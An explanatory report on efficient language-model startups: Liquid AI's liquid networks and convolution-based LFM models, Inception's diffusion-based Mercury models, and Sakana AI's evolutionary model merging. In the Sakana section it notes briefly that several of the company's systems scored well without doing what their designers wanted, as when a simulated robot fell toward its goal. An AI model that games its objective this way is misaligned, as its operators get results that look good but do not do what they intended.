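A model that runs on the user's device works without an internet connection, keeps data private and costs nothing per token beyond electricity. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) suggests uses such as sorting email, managing a calendar and running dozens of agents in the background. A business can also fine-tune such a model, or train it further on the business's own examples, with a single graphics processor. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) concedes that small models cannot match the largest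 ones in breadth or depth, but the company is betting that many jobs don't require either.

This argument applies equally to any kind of network. Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families also include models small enough for a phone. Liquid AI therefore also has to show that a network with less attention performs better than a transformer of the same size.

### An MIT spin-off backed by chipmakers

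Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner, Alexander Amini and Daniela Rus launched Liquid AI in December 2023. Liquid AI (2023) describes all four as scientists from MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which Rus directed. MIT News reports that Hasani, now chief executive, told TechCrunch the company's models were more "reliable" and "explainable". In *Liquid Foundation Models*, which introduced its first language models, Liquid AI said it also aimed to show that performance "isn't just about scale".

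Liquid AI raised $46.6 million in 2023 and another $250 million in December 2024. AMD, the chipmaker that later bought World Labs, led the second round (SiliconANGLE's *Liquid AI raises $250M led by AMD* (2024) lists the other investors). That round valued the company at $2.3 billion, according to McKay's *AMD Leads $250M Investment in Liquid AI, Betting on Worm-Inspired AI Architecture*. AMD, Qualcomm and Ambarella endorsed its latest models, and it has also worked with Intel. All four sell chips for devices and stand to gain if AI moves out of data centres, so their support is weak evidence of what users want. Downloads are slightly better evidence, and the page for Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-2.6B* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed about 117,000 in one month.

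### Liquid time-constant networks

The company's name comes from a kind of network that Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, modelled loosely on the nerve cells of small animals. Each artificial neuron has a state x that changes continuously according to

dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) × x + f × A.

Here τ and A are learned constants, and f is the output of a small neural network that looks at the current input and the states of the neurons. The neuron's effective time constant, which measures how slowly it responds, is

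τ / (1 + τ × f).

Suppose τ is 1 second and A is 1. With no input, f is 0, and the state decays towards zero with a time constant of 1 second. If a strong input raises f to 4, the time constant drops to 0.2 seconds and the state moves towards 4/5, or 0.8. Starting from zero, it reaches about 0.5 within 0.2 seconds. The neuron can respond quickly to a sudden change and then decay slowly once the input stops. Hasani and colleagues also proved that the state always stays within fixed bounds, however large the input becomes, which is useful for controlling a machine.

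The best-known results came from driving. *Liquid Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that as few as 19 liquid neurons were enough for high-quality autonomous control. Those neurons only computed the steering. Convolutional layers with many more parameters first reduced each camera image to a short list of features. Keeping a car in its lane is also a much narrower task than writing text, and it depends mostly on what the camera saw in the last few moments.

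These networks needed a lot of computation because a program had to solve the equation numerically, taking several small steps for every input. A 2022 successor called CfC replaced the solver with a formula and was about as accurate with much less computation, according to *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026). It still had to process its input in order, which is a serious disadvantage when the training text runs to trillions of tokens.

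### State-space models and exact recall

State-space models use a similar but simpler equation, which lets a computer process a whole training text in parallel:

x' = Ax + Bu

y = Cx

The input is u, the output is y, and x is a list of numbers that summarizes the input so far. The matrix A (unrelated to the constant A above) controls how the summary changes by itself, B controls how the input enters it, and C controls what the layer reads out. Because text arrives one token at a time, the program turns the first equation into a rule for updating the summary at each token. If the summary is a single number with A = −0.1, each step keeps about 90% of the old value. A token's contribution falls to 37% after 10 tokens and to less than 1% after 50. Real layers track many numbers that fade at different rates.

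S4, an influential early version, used the same A, B and C for every token, so it could not treat a name as more important than a comma. Mamba, a later design, lets the input affect how the summary changes, which brings it close to a liquid network. If f depends only on the input, the liquid equation becomes a state-space model in which A and B vary with the input. Hasani, Lechner and others combined liquid networks with state-space models in a 2023 design called Liquid-S4.

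The summary never grows, so the millionth token takes no more computation or memory than the tenth. The drawback is poorer recall. *Repeat After Me* (2024) proves that no state-space model can copy arbitrary text unless its summary grows in proportion to the text's length. With a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, a random token carries 16 bits of information, so 1,000 of them carry 16,000 bits. If the summary has fewer bits than that, some different texts must produce the same summary, and the model has no way to determine which one to repeat. A transformer avoids this problem because it can access the earlier text directly.

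State-space models rarely reach this limit in practice. A summary of a million 16-bit numbers could in principle store a million random tokens, yet the models often fail on much shorter texts. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the cause is partly how the models are trained. Mamba learned to copy and recall much more easily when its starting parameters were set to make its layers behave more like attention. Most developers have preferred to build hybrid models by adding a few attention layers.

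Several companies sell or release models with state-space layers. Cartesia, whose founders helped invent S4 and Mamba, uses them to generate speech. The design suits audio well because audio is a long, steady stream in which listeners notice delays more than forgotten details. Success with speech is little evidence of how the same layers would handle a long contract, where the exact wording matters. IBM's Granite-4.0-H language models combine state-space layers with attention, and Liquid AI has compared their speed with that of its own models.

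### The search that dropped state-space layers

Liquid AI used an automated search to design LFM2, its second series of "liquid foundation models". The search had four main steps:

1. Assemble a candidate network from a menu of layers, including attention, short convolutions, S4, Mamba, Liquid-S4 and CfC.
2. Train the candidate and score it on more than 50 internal evaluations.
3. Run it on a Samsung phone and a laptop with an AMD chip, measuring the delay before the first token, the speed after that and the peak memory.
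4. Discard candidates that are too slow or too large, and keep those that offer the best trade-offs between quality, speed and memory.

Measuring on real devices proved very important, because the two metrics used in an earlier prototype, prediction loss and the size of the stored context, did not reliably predict quality on tasks or speed on a phone.

The search repeatedly selected models built mostly from short convolutions, with a few attention layers. Adding state-space layers, including the company's own liquid layers, did not improve overall quality and usually made the models slower or increased their memory use. Many state-space designs already contain a short convolution, and Liquid AI concluded that this convolution and a little attention provide most of the benefit on a device.

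That conclusion applies to small models serving one user at a time, with at most about 32,000 tokens of context. A fixed-size summary saves the most on longer texts, so a search at a million tokens might have had a different winner. The account of the search also gives no scores for the rejected designs, so it is hard to tell by how much they lost.

The chosen layer is called a gated short convolution. It computes a value h and two gates, B and C, from the numbers at each position. It multiplies h by B, takes a weighted sum over the last few positions, and multiplies the result by C. For example, three successive tokens might have values of 2, 4 and 6 and B gates of 1, 0 and 1. Multiplying by B gives 2, 0 and 6. With convolution weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the sum is 0.4 + 0 + 3 = 3.4, and a C gate of 0.5 reduces it to 1.7. The convolution weights stay the same for every text, but the gates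 depend on the input, so the layer can ignore a token, as it did the second one here. A final layer mixes the results from many such channels.

The table shows how many tokens per second each model generates on a Samsung Galaxy S25 phone after prompts of about 1,000 and 4,000 tokens. The models differ somewhat in size.

| Model | Main layers | After 1,000 tokens | After 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
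| LFM2-1.2B | Convolutions, some attention | 69.8 | 55.5 |
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | State-space layers, some attention | 46.1 | 44.1 |
| Granite-4.0-1B | Attention | 41.3 | 25.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Attention | 54.6 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | Mostly attention over a short window | 67.5 | 67.1 |

LFM2 was much faster than most of the transformers, but Gemma, in which most layers attend only to recent tokens, nearly matched it after the short prompt and beat it after the long one. LFM2 was also 20% slower after the long prompt than after the short one, compared with 4% for IBM's hybrid. LFM2's lead over state-space models would probably shrink further on longer texts.

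### LFM3 and the memory it saves

For LFM3, released in October 2026, Liquid AI repeated the search on 14 combinations of hardware and software. It tried replacing some of the convolutions with other layers, and attention over a short window, as in Gemma, gave the best balance of quality and speed. The text model, LFM3-1.7B, has 24 layers, of which 13 are convolutions over 7 tokens, 5 use attention over a window of 256 tokens, and 6 use full attention.

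A convolution over 7 tokens reaches back 6 positions and a 256-token window reaches back 255. Stacking all the convolutions and windows together gives a reach of

13 × 6 + 5 × 255 = 1,353 tokens.

Anything earlier can influence the next token only through the six full-attention layers, so these have to do all the long-distance recall.

They also take up nearly all the memory for the context. A full-attention layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token, so that it need not recompute them. LFM3-1.7B accepts up to 262,144 tokens, which Liquid AI lists as 256K. At that length, counting what one layer stores for one token as one entry, the totals are:

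| Layers | Number | Entries per layer | Total entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 6 | 262,144 | 1,572,864 |
| 256-token window | 5 | 256 | 1,280 |
| Convolution | 13 | 6 | 78 |
| All of LFM3 | 24 | | 1,574,222 |
| 24 full-attention layers | 24 | 262,144 | 6,291,456 |

LFM3 therefore stores about a quarter as much as a network of the same depth with full attention in every layer. In LFM2, each attention entry has 1,024 numbers, or about 2 kilobytes at 16 bits each. If LFM3's entries are the same size, a full context takes 3.2 gigabytes instead of 12.9. The model's parameters take about 1 gigabyte when compressed to 4 bits each.

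The saving also speeds up generation, because the device has to read the parameters and the stored entries from memory for every new token. A device that reads 50 gigabytes per second could generate at most about 12 tokens per second with LFM3's layout, but fewer than 4 with full attention in every layer.

The same saving is possible without convolutions. A 24-layer transformer with 4 full-attention layers and 20 windowed ones would store even less, about 17% of the full amount. Convolutions reduce the computation needed in the other layers, which matters most on short texts.

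### Quality and speed against similar models

Liquid AI compared LFM3-1.7B with models up to nearly six times its size. Some of the scores, out of 100, are below.

| Benchmark | LFM3-1.7B | MiniCPM5-2B (2.5B) | Qwen3.5-4B (4.7B) | Qwen3.5-9B (9.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench (business software) | 41.3 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 15.1 |
| BFCL v4 (calling tools) | 71.4 | 62.7 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 73.0 | 62.1 | 38.2 | 48.8 |
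| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 43.4 | 34.8 | 41.2 | 51.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 63.4 | 65.2 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| RULER 128K (recall from long texts) | 65.5 | 38.0 | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| Average of all benchmarks | 49.4 | 39.2 | 39.3 | 47.2 |

LFM3 does best at using tools and following instructions, and less well on questions that require a lot of knowledge. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, access to tools such as search raised its score from 7.2% to 13.9%. But searching the web requires an internet connection and sends queries off the device, which reduces the privacy that Liquid AI advertises.

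The recall problem of cheaper layers cannot fully explain the RULER score, because the Qwen3.5 models also mix attention with cheaper layers and score about 20 points higher. The Qwen3.5 models' greater size or different training may matter more.

Some of LFM3's lead probably comes from Liquid AI training it to work inside popular agent programs such as OpenClaw, which some of the benchmarks also use. That advantage is fair if users run the same software, and it fits the company's case for specialisation, but it is not evidence for using convolutions.

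The results also depend on how Liquid AI runs the comparisons. When it released LFM2.5-2.6B, it reported a score of 62.6 for the rival model Qwen3.5-9B on Multi-IF, a test of following instructions over several turns. In the LFM3 announcement, it reported 84.4. Qwen3.5-9B's score on IFBench fell from 56.5 to 48.8. Differences this large could easily change the order of models on a single benchmark. Liquid AI produced all the published scores for LFM3, but outsiders can repeat the tests because the company released the weights. *LFM3-1.7B-GGUF* provides a version for ordinary computers under the company's own licence.

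After adjusting for size, LFM3 is about as fast as LFM2-1.2B on short prompts across a range of devices, and about 25% faster with 8,000 tokens of context.

Two weeks before LFM3, Liquid AI released a larger model with the older mix of convolutions and full attention. *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes a mixture of experts, a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, in this case 2 billion of 24 billion. The model scored higher than Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on AutomationBench (27.7 to 8.7) and IFBench (74.7 to 64.2), but lower on SWE-bench Verified (51.0 to 66.2) and GPQA Diamond (74.4 to 83.7).

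LFM2.5-24B-A2B generates 184 tokens per second on an Apple M5 Max and runs up to 1.7 times as fast on a device as comparable mixtures of experts. Qwen's model uses 3 billion parameters per token, so Liquid AI's would be 1.5 times as fast if speed depended only on that number. Most of the advantage may therefore come from using fewer parameters per token, with the layers that need less computation adding relatively little.

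When small models reason at length about hard questions, they are prone to repeating the same phrase until they run out of space. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B did this in 10.2% of its answers to difficult mathematics and coding problems. Further training cut this to 1.4% by teaching the model to prefer other words at the point where a loop began. Liquid AI still advises against using LFM2.5-2.6B for coding agents or tasks that need much knowledge.

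### How much of the liquid idea survives

Liquid AI still emphasises its origins. In AMD's *Hack the Edge*, Hasani traces the architecture to the dynamics of worm brains, and McKinsey's *The case for liquid foundation models* states that the company does not design transformers. Neither description fits its current models very well. They contain no differential equation, no learned time constant and no state that evolves continuously. Their attention layers, feed-forward layers, tokens and training method are close to those of an ordinary transformer.

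The main idea LFM2 keeps from liquid networks is that the input should control how the network processes it. LFM2 does this with gates. Liquid AI says that liquid networks inspired this feature, and *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* accordingly calls LFM2 "liquid-inspired". But gates appeared in recurrent networks in the 1990s, and Mamba and several of its predecessors combined them with short convolutions before LFM2 did. Other researchers still develop the idea more literally. *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026), for example, builds a network around a liquid form of attention.

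The early promise of explainable models has not carried over to LFM3 either. Researchers can follow the activity of 19 neurons one by one, but that model has 1.7 billion parameters, and its gates do not make the combined behaviour of those parameters easy to understand.

Liquid AI also relies on scale more than its slogan implies. It trained LFM3-1.7B on 22 trillion tokens, or about 13,000 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. By the 6ND estimate, this took 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP, a little under 40% of Chinchilla's compute, though the model has only one-fortieth as many parameters. LFM2 also learned partly by imitating the predictions of an older, larger Liquid AI model. The company has shown that small models can do useful work with fewer attention layers, but a good part of their quality comes from the amount of text they were trained on.

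## Inception and language models that generate by diffusion

Inception, like Liquid AI, wants to make language models faster, but by changing the order in which they generate text. Its Mercury models produce many tokens at once and refine them over several rounds. They are among the fastest language models on sale, but they are only about as capable as the budget models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and well behind those companies' best.

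### The limit on writing one token at a time

Stefano Ermon, Inception's chief executive, objects to autoregressive generation because it limits speed. A 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 sequential passes through the network. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds, the answer takes 10 seconds, and adding chips shortens a pass only up to a point. A model that produced ten tokens per pass could finish in one second.

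The chips also spend much of each pass waiting for the model's parameters to arrive from memory, so processing many tokens in one pass adds little time. In *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) point out that transformers replaced recurrent networks because transformers made training parallel, and they expect diffusion to make generation parallel too. They also argue that faster generation can make a model more capable, because the model can reason for longer before the user loses patience and reinforcement learning can draw on more attempts. Volodymyr Kuleshov co-founded Inception, so he has a stake in the prediction.

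The ICLR Blogposts article *dLLM* uses Sutton's bitter lesson to argue that left-to-right order is an assumption researchers built into language models, and that a more general method might do better without it. But the assumption is sensible, since people write text to be read in that order.

Ordinary models can also produce more than one token per pass. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. A busy server can keep its chips occupied by handling many users' requests together, although this does not make any one answer arrive sooner.

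Ermon, an associate professor at Stanford, founded Inception with Kuleshov, of Cornell, and Aditya Grover, of UCLA. Ermon had co-written an influential 2021 paper on generating images by diffusion and one of the 2024 papers that brought text diffusion close to autoregressive quality in small models. The company, based in Redwood City, California, raised $50 million in November 2025 from Microsoft, Nvidia, Snowflake and others, according to The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model*. AMI Labs raised about twenty times as much four months later.

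Inception's customers mostly use Mercury for tasks where speed matters. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* reports that OpenCall's AI phone agents have a median response time of about 170 milliseconds with Mercury. Augment Code, which makes a coding tool, uses Mercury to condense the record of long sessions, which cut the time from about 150 seconds to 27 and the cost by 90%. It also uses Mercury to find tools and to decide which model should handle a request, a role in which Mercury supports other language models rather than replacing them.

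### How masked diffusion works

The step-by-step removal of noise that Atlas uses for images does not transfer directly to text, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but a token cannot become slightly different. Most open diffusion language models hide tokens instead, replacing them with a blank called a mask. (This has nothing to do with the masking in attention.) Training works as follows:

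1. The program takes a text and draws a random number t between 0 and 1.
2. It hides each token with probability t.
3. The network receives the partly hidden text and outputs probabilities for the token at each hidden position. It can use the visible tokens on both sides.
4. The program computes the loss and adjusts the parameters, as in ordinary training.

The loss for a text x is

L(x) = average of (1/t) × Σ −ln p(xᵢ | z),

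where z is the partly hidden text, the sum runs over the hidden tokens xᵢ, and the average is over all the random choices of t and of which tokens to hide. Suppose a text has four tokens, t is 0.5, and the program hides two of them. If the network gives the correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the sum is 0.69 + 1.39 = 2.08, and dividing by 0.5 gives 4.16, or 1.04 per token. The division makes up for the visible tokens, which contribute nothing to the sum.

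A masked diffusion model's loss, averaged over different shares of hidden tokens, is never lower than its true loss on the whole text. Researchers can therefore compare it with an autoregressive model's loss, knowing that any error makes the diffusion model look worse than it is. Google's BERT learned to fill in hidden tokens in 2018, but its training always hid about the same small share. Varying the share from almost none to almost all prepares the network for every stage of writing a text from nothing. In 2024, *Simple and Effective Masked Diffusion Language Models*, by Sahoo, Arriola and colleagues, used this loss to close much of the gap in quality between earlier diffusion models and autoregressive ones.

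To generate, the program starts with nothing but masks. In each round the network predicts every hidden token, and the program keeps some of the predictions, usually the most confident. A six-token answer might develop like this, with a black square for each mask:

| Round | Text after the round |
|---|---|
| Start | ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ ■ |
| 1 | She ■ ■ in ■ ■ |
| 2 | She sells ■ in New ■ |
| 3 | She sells shoes in New York |

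An autoregressive model would need six passes for this sentence instead of three.

### Blocks, corrections and fewer rounds

This basic version needs the length of the answer before it starts. Most newer models avoid this problem by generating the answer in blocks. They generate each block by diffusion, conditioned on the blocks before it, until the answer ends. Open models use blocks of 16 to 256 tokens. Once a block is finished, the program can store its keys and values and reuse them for later blocks, as an autoregressive model does with earlier tokens.

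Basic masked diffusion also cannot correct itself, because a revealed token stays fixed. One solution is remasking, which hides a few of the revealed tokens again so that the network can predict them with more context. On MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing, Kuleshov and colleagues report that remasking scored 0.40 with 1,024 rounds and 0.66 with 4,096, compared with 0.04 for plain masked diffusion and 0.76 for an autoregressive model. Remasking clearly helps, but 4,096 rounds is more passes than an ordinary model needs for a 1,000-token answer. Another approach starts from random tokens instead of masks and lets the network change any of them in any round.

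Developers reduce the number of rounds by distillation. They let the trained model generate text, then train it further to reach in one round the result that previously took two. Repeating this can cut 20 rounds to 10, then to 5, but quality tends to suffer. Kuleshov and colleagues acknowledge that a diffusion model can often produce a good answer slowly but struggles to produce it quickly.

Inception's announcement of Mercury 3 does not say which of these techniques the model uses.

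### Fewer passes, more arithmetic

The next table shows the work needed to generate a 1,000-token answer, excluding the pass that processes the user's prompt. The round numbers are illustrative and do not describe Mercury.

| Method | Passes | Positions computed per pass | Total positions computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Diffusion on the whole answer, 200 rounds | 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 |
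| Ten blocks of 100 tokens, 20 rounds each | 200 | 100 | 20,000 |
| The same blocks, 10 rounds each | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |
| The same blocks, 5 rounds each | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |

The last method needs a twentieth of the passes but does five times as much arithmetic as the autoregressive model. If reading the parameters takes nearly all the time in a pass, the answer arrives almost 20 times faster. If the server is busy with other users and arithmetic is the bottleneck, the answer uses five times as much of its capacity. Diffusion can therefore make a model much faster for each user without making it cheaper to run. Some recent designs reduce the extra arithmetic by using a large network to process the finished text and a small one for the repeated rounds.

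### When tokens chosen together clash

Revealing several tokens in the same round can also make the text worse. Suppose an answer names a city, and "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely. A perfect model gives "New" and "Los" a probability of one half each in the first position, and "York" and "Angeles" one half each in the second. If the program draws both tokens in the same round, it draws them independently:

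| First token | Second token | True probability | Probability with independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | York | 50% | 25% |
| Los | Angeles | 50% | 25% |
| New | Angeles | 0% | 25% |
| Los | York | 0% | 25% |

Half the answers name a city that does not exist. An autoregressive model avoids this because it already has "New" in its input when it chooses the next token.

Always taking the most likely token doesn't solve the problem. Suppose "New York" has a probability of 40%, and "Los Angeles" and "Los Alamos" have 30% each. The most likely first token is "Los", at 60%, and the most likely second token is "York", at 40%, which gives "Los York". Revealing only "Los", the more confident prediction, would fix this but require another pass through the network to predict the second token.

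The amount lost in a round has an exact measure, called the conditional total correlation:

C = (sum of the entropies of the separate tokens) − (entropy of the tokens together).

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. In the first example, each token is as uncertain as a coin toss, and so is the pair, so C = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. *ParallelBench* (2025) uses a theorem that no model can get below this loss if it chooses the tokens independently. A lemma in *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) splits the error in a round into C and the errors in the individual predictions. More training data and larger networks can reduce the prediction errors but not C. *Scheduling Thoughts* (2026) extends the analysis to the whole answer. Its bound is the sum of the error the model would make when revealing tokens one at a time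 and a term that depends on C in each group of tokens.

The limit these results set on speed varies with the text, because C depends on the text. C is zero when the context leaves no doubt about the tokens, as in the fixed parts of a form or a computer program. It is also zero when the choices are unrelated. If a story could equally well contain a red car, a red van, a blue car or a blue van, the model can choose the colour and the vehicle at the same time without loss.

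The two cases are hard to tell apart. "Red or blue" and "car or van" have the same individual probabilities as "New or Los" and "York or Angeles", although C is 0 bits for the first pair and 1 bit for the second. Most programs use the individual probabilities to choose which tokens to reveal, but these only put an upper limit on C. Asadov, Kayumov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Dependency Can a Marginal Rule See?*, estimated C for groups of tokens in four masked diffusion models. On three of them, even the best prediction of C from individual probabilities was off by about one bit, as much as the entire loss in the New York example.

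*DAPD* (2026) addresses this by using the network's attention to estimate which hidden tokens depend on each other, then revealing together only tokens with no direct link. Its developers consider indirect links negligible in ordinary language, and the method ignores them because a stricter rule would leave too few tokens to reveal in each round.

Rare clashes still matter in long answers. If a 1,000-token answer contained 20 pairs of tokens, each with a 5% chance of clashing, it would avoid every clash only 36% of the time. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors uses the same arithmetic. In both cases the model has to be able to correct its mistakes, which takes a diffusion model extra rounds.

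### From Mercury 1 to Mercury 3

Inception introduced Mercury in February 2025 and published a technical report that June. Kuleshov and colleagues call Mercury the first commercial diffusion language model and report speeds of over 1,000 tokens per second for each user on standard graphics processors. Previously, only chips built specifically to run language models had reached such speeds.

Mercury 2 followed in February 2026 and added reasoning. The Decoder reported that it answered in 1.7 seconds on average, compared with 14.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Mercury 2 scored higher on AIME, a mathematics competition (91 to 78), but lower on the science questions of GPQA Diamond (74 to 90) and on TAU, a test of using tools (53 to 80). Microsoft, one of Inception's investors, offers the model to its cloud customers, according to Microsoft Azure's *Mercury-2*.

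Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has measured Mercury 2 and its successor, Mercury 2.5, which came out in September 2026. The company's Intelligence Index combines scores from about ten benchmarks. The speeds below are in tokens per second.

| Model | Release | Inception's speed | Artificial Analysis' speed | Intelligence Index (version 4.3.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury 2 | February 2026 | 1,009 | 939 in July, 455 in October | 11 |
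| Mercury 2.5 | September 2026 | 1,107 | 728 to 770 | 12 |
| Mercury 3 | October 2026 | 1,068 | not measured | not measured |

The outside tests confirm that Mercury is very fast. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Mercury 2 fastest, at more than twice the speed of the next model. The later drop to 455 shows that speed depends on the service as well as the model, since a provider can change the hardware or how many users share it.

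Inception described Mercury 2.5 as 40% more intelligent than Mercury 2, but Artificial Analysis' *Inception* shows a smaller gain, from a score of 11 to 12. The two figures may come from different benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *Mercury 2.5* gives a median of 13 for models in the same price range, slightly above Mercury 2.5's score.

In one set of measurements, Mercury 2.5 took 3.59 seconds to begin its answer and 4.26 seconds in total to complete 500 tokens. It therefore wrote the answer in 0.67 seconds, at 742 tokens per second, and probably spent much of the earlier wait reasoning. At that speed, it could write about 2,700 tokens of reasoning in 3.59 seconds. A model running at 100 tokens per second would take 27 seconds to write as much. This is good support for Ermon's view that speed matters more now that models reason before they answer.

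Mercury 3, released on 19 October, accepts up to a million tokens of context, nearly four times as many as Mercury 2.5. It is more than 40 times the size of Mercury 1, but Inception has not disclosed its parameter count (Hiner, 2026, *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*). The company's size comparison uses total parameters, so Mercury 3 may be a mixture of experts, like Liquid AI's larger model. This would help explain how it grew so much without slowing down.

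Inception reports that benchmark scores tripled between the smaller version of Mercury 1 and Mercury 3, and concludes that the scaling laws of autoregressive models also hold for diffusion. The increase shows that larger diffusion models can be much better, but it does not establish a scaling law. That would require holding data and training methods constant, and both improved in the twenty months between the two models.

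### How Mercury 3 compares with the strongest models

Inception mainly compares Mercury 3 with two small, cheap models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. It reports that Mercury 3 outperforms both on a range of benchmarks and runs four to eight times as fast. Luna costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, according to SnipVote's *Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, and a new price war* (2026). OpenAI charges 80 times as much for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model.

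In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2. Both scored higher than Gemini 4 Carbon (60) and Claude Opus 5.5 (59). These scores aren't directly comparable with Mercury 2.5's 12, because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the index's benchmarks in late October, but the new benchmarks probably don't explain a gap of almost 50 points. Mercury 3 should have narrowed the gap, but by mid-November Artificial Analysis still listed only the two earlier models. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, had also found no outside test of the model at its launch.

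The early evidence from customers is promising but thin. TinyFish, which builds web agents, tried Mercury 3 on 50 tasks on live websites. The model completed half of them, significantly more than GPT-6.1 Sol, a stronger OpenAI model than Luna. Octen, a search company, got complete answers for smart glasses in a median of 2.2 seconds, of which Mercury 3 took 0.9. Inception published both results in its launch announcement, which was unlikely to include customers with disappointing results.

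Mercury 3's price is consistent with the earlier point about arithmetic. At launch it costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.35 per million output tokens, which is 30% less than Luna for output. These are half the standard prices of $0.20 and $0.70, at which Mercury 3 would cost twice as much as Luna for input and 40% more for output. Ermon told Hiner that Inception may be able to make the launch price permanent. Until it does, the main reason to choose Mercury over Luna is speed.

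### Agents that made their own model faster

Inception also used groups of Mercury 3 agents to improve Mercury 3. Hiner reports that the agents made the model 16% faster, on top of the improvements by Inception's staff. If the published speed of 1,068 tokens per second includes this gain, the model would have run at about 920 without it.

The company describes this as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. The agents did improve the system they run on, and faster agents can finish the next round of work sooner. But Inception has reported only one gain. Five rounds of 16% each would double the speed, though engineers who speed up software usually find the largest savings first. Hiner's account also omits what the agents changed and how much computation they used.

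A faster model is not necessarily more capable. Inception's 16% refers only to how quickly one model produces its output, while METR's estimate for Anthropic concerned how quickly the company's models improve on benchmarks. The extra speed could still lead to better models if Inception uses it to generate more attempts for reinforcement learning.

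## Sakana AI: model merging, automated research and corrected claims

Like Inception, the Tokyo startup Sakana AI uses AI to improve AI, but it was founded on the broader idea that a lab with little computing power can make progress by recombining what others have built. It has merged open models into new ones, written programs that do research or rewrite their own code, and now sells a service that divides work among other companies' models. Some of this work has held up well, but the company had to correct its most dramatic claim, and several of its systems scored well without doing what their designers wanted.

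### Intelligence from constraint

David Ha (chief executive), Llion Jones (chief technology officer) and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI in 2023. At a symposium in October 2026, Ha said that adding more computation and data is not the only way forward (Sakana AI, 2026, in Japanese). He thinks that intelligence comes from constraint and that brains, language and culture all arose from scarcity. "Sakana" is Japanese for fish, and Ha holds that intelligence lies in the shoal rather than in any single fish.

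Ha illustrated the point with his old experiments on simulated walking robots. When he required the program to limit the robot's size and energy use, it evolved a small robot that walked like an insect. Without those limits, it produced a giant robot with no brain that fell over towards the goal. The experiments also show a weakness of evolutionary search, which finds whatever scores well, even if it isn't what the designer wanted. Most of Sakana AI's later problems are of this kind.

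Jones doubts that scaling the transformer, which he helped invent, will be enough to reach general intelligence. When Sakana AI (2026) announced a research group that shares his doubts, it said that current systems state falsehoods confidently, do badly in truly new situations and use a lot of energy. Jones also argues that the transformer's success has stifled the kind of free research that produced it.

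Ha also has a commercial reason to recombine models. He calls foundation models, the large models that companies build products on, one of the fastest-depreciating assets in history. If he is right, a small company may be better off reusing them than paying to train its own.

### How evolutionary merging works

In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024) set out to make a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started with three "parent" models of 7 billion parameters each, one trained further on Japanese and two on mathematics in English. All three descended from Mistral-7B, so their parameters correspond one to one.

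Their first method mixes the parents' parameters. Subtracting Mistral's parameters from a parent's leaves the changes that its further training made. The program then combines the three sets of changes:

1. It drops a share of each parent's changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.
2. Where the parents changed a parameter in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the dominant direction.
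3. It takes a weighted combination of what remains and adds it to Mistral's parameters.

Suppose a parameter is 0.50 in Mistral and 0.70, 0.60 and 0.45 in the three parent models. The changes are +0.20, +0.10 and −0.05. If the program discards the negative change and averages the other two, the new value is 0.65. A plain average of the parents would give 0.58, because the third parent's decrease would partly cancel the other two increases.

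Each parent has two settings, its weight and the share of its changes to keep, so a recipe consists of six numbers. People who merged models by hand chose such numbers by intuition. Akiba and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm, which draws each new batch of candidate recipes around the best of the last batch, much like the search a JEPA uses to plan. They scored each recipe by how well the merged model did on 1,069 school mathematics problems translated into Japanese. An answer counts only if the final number is right and the reasoning is in Japanese.

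The researchers tried 1,000 merging recipes and kept the best. The search takes little compute because it trains no models. Scoring all the merged models took about 4.5 × 10^18 FLOP, assuming 2 FLOP per parameter per token and an average of 300 tokens for a problem and its answer. Training the Japanese parent model on 100 billion tokens of Japanese text took an estimated 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 900 times as much, at 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

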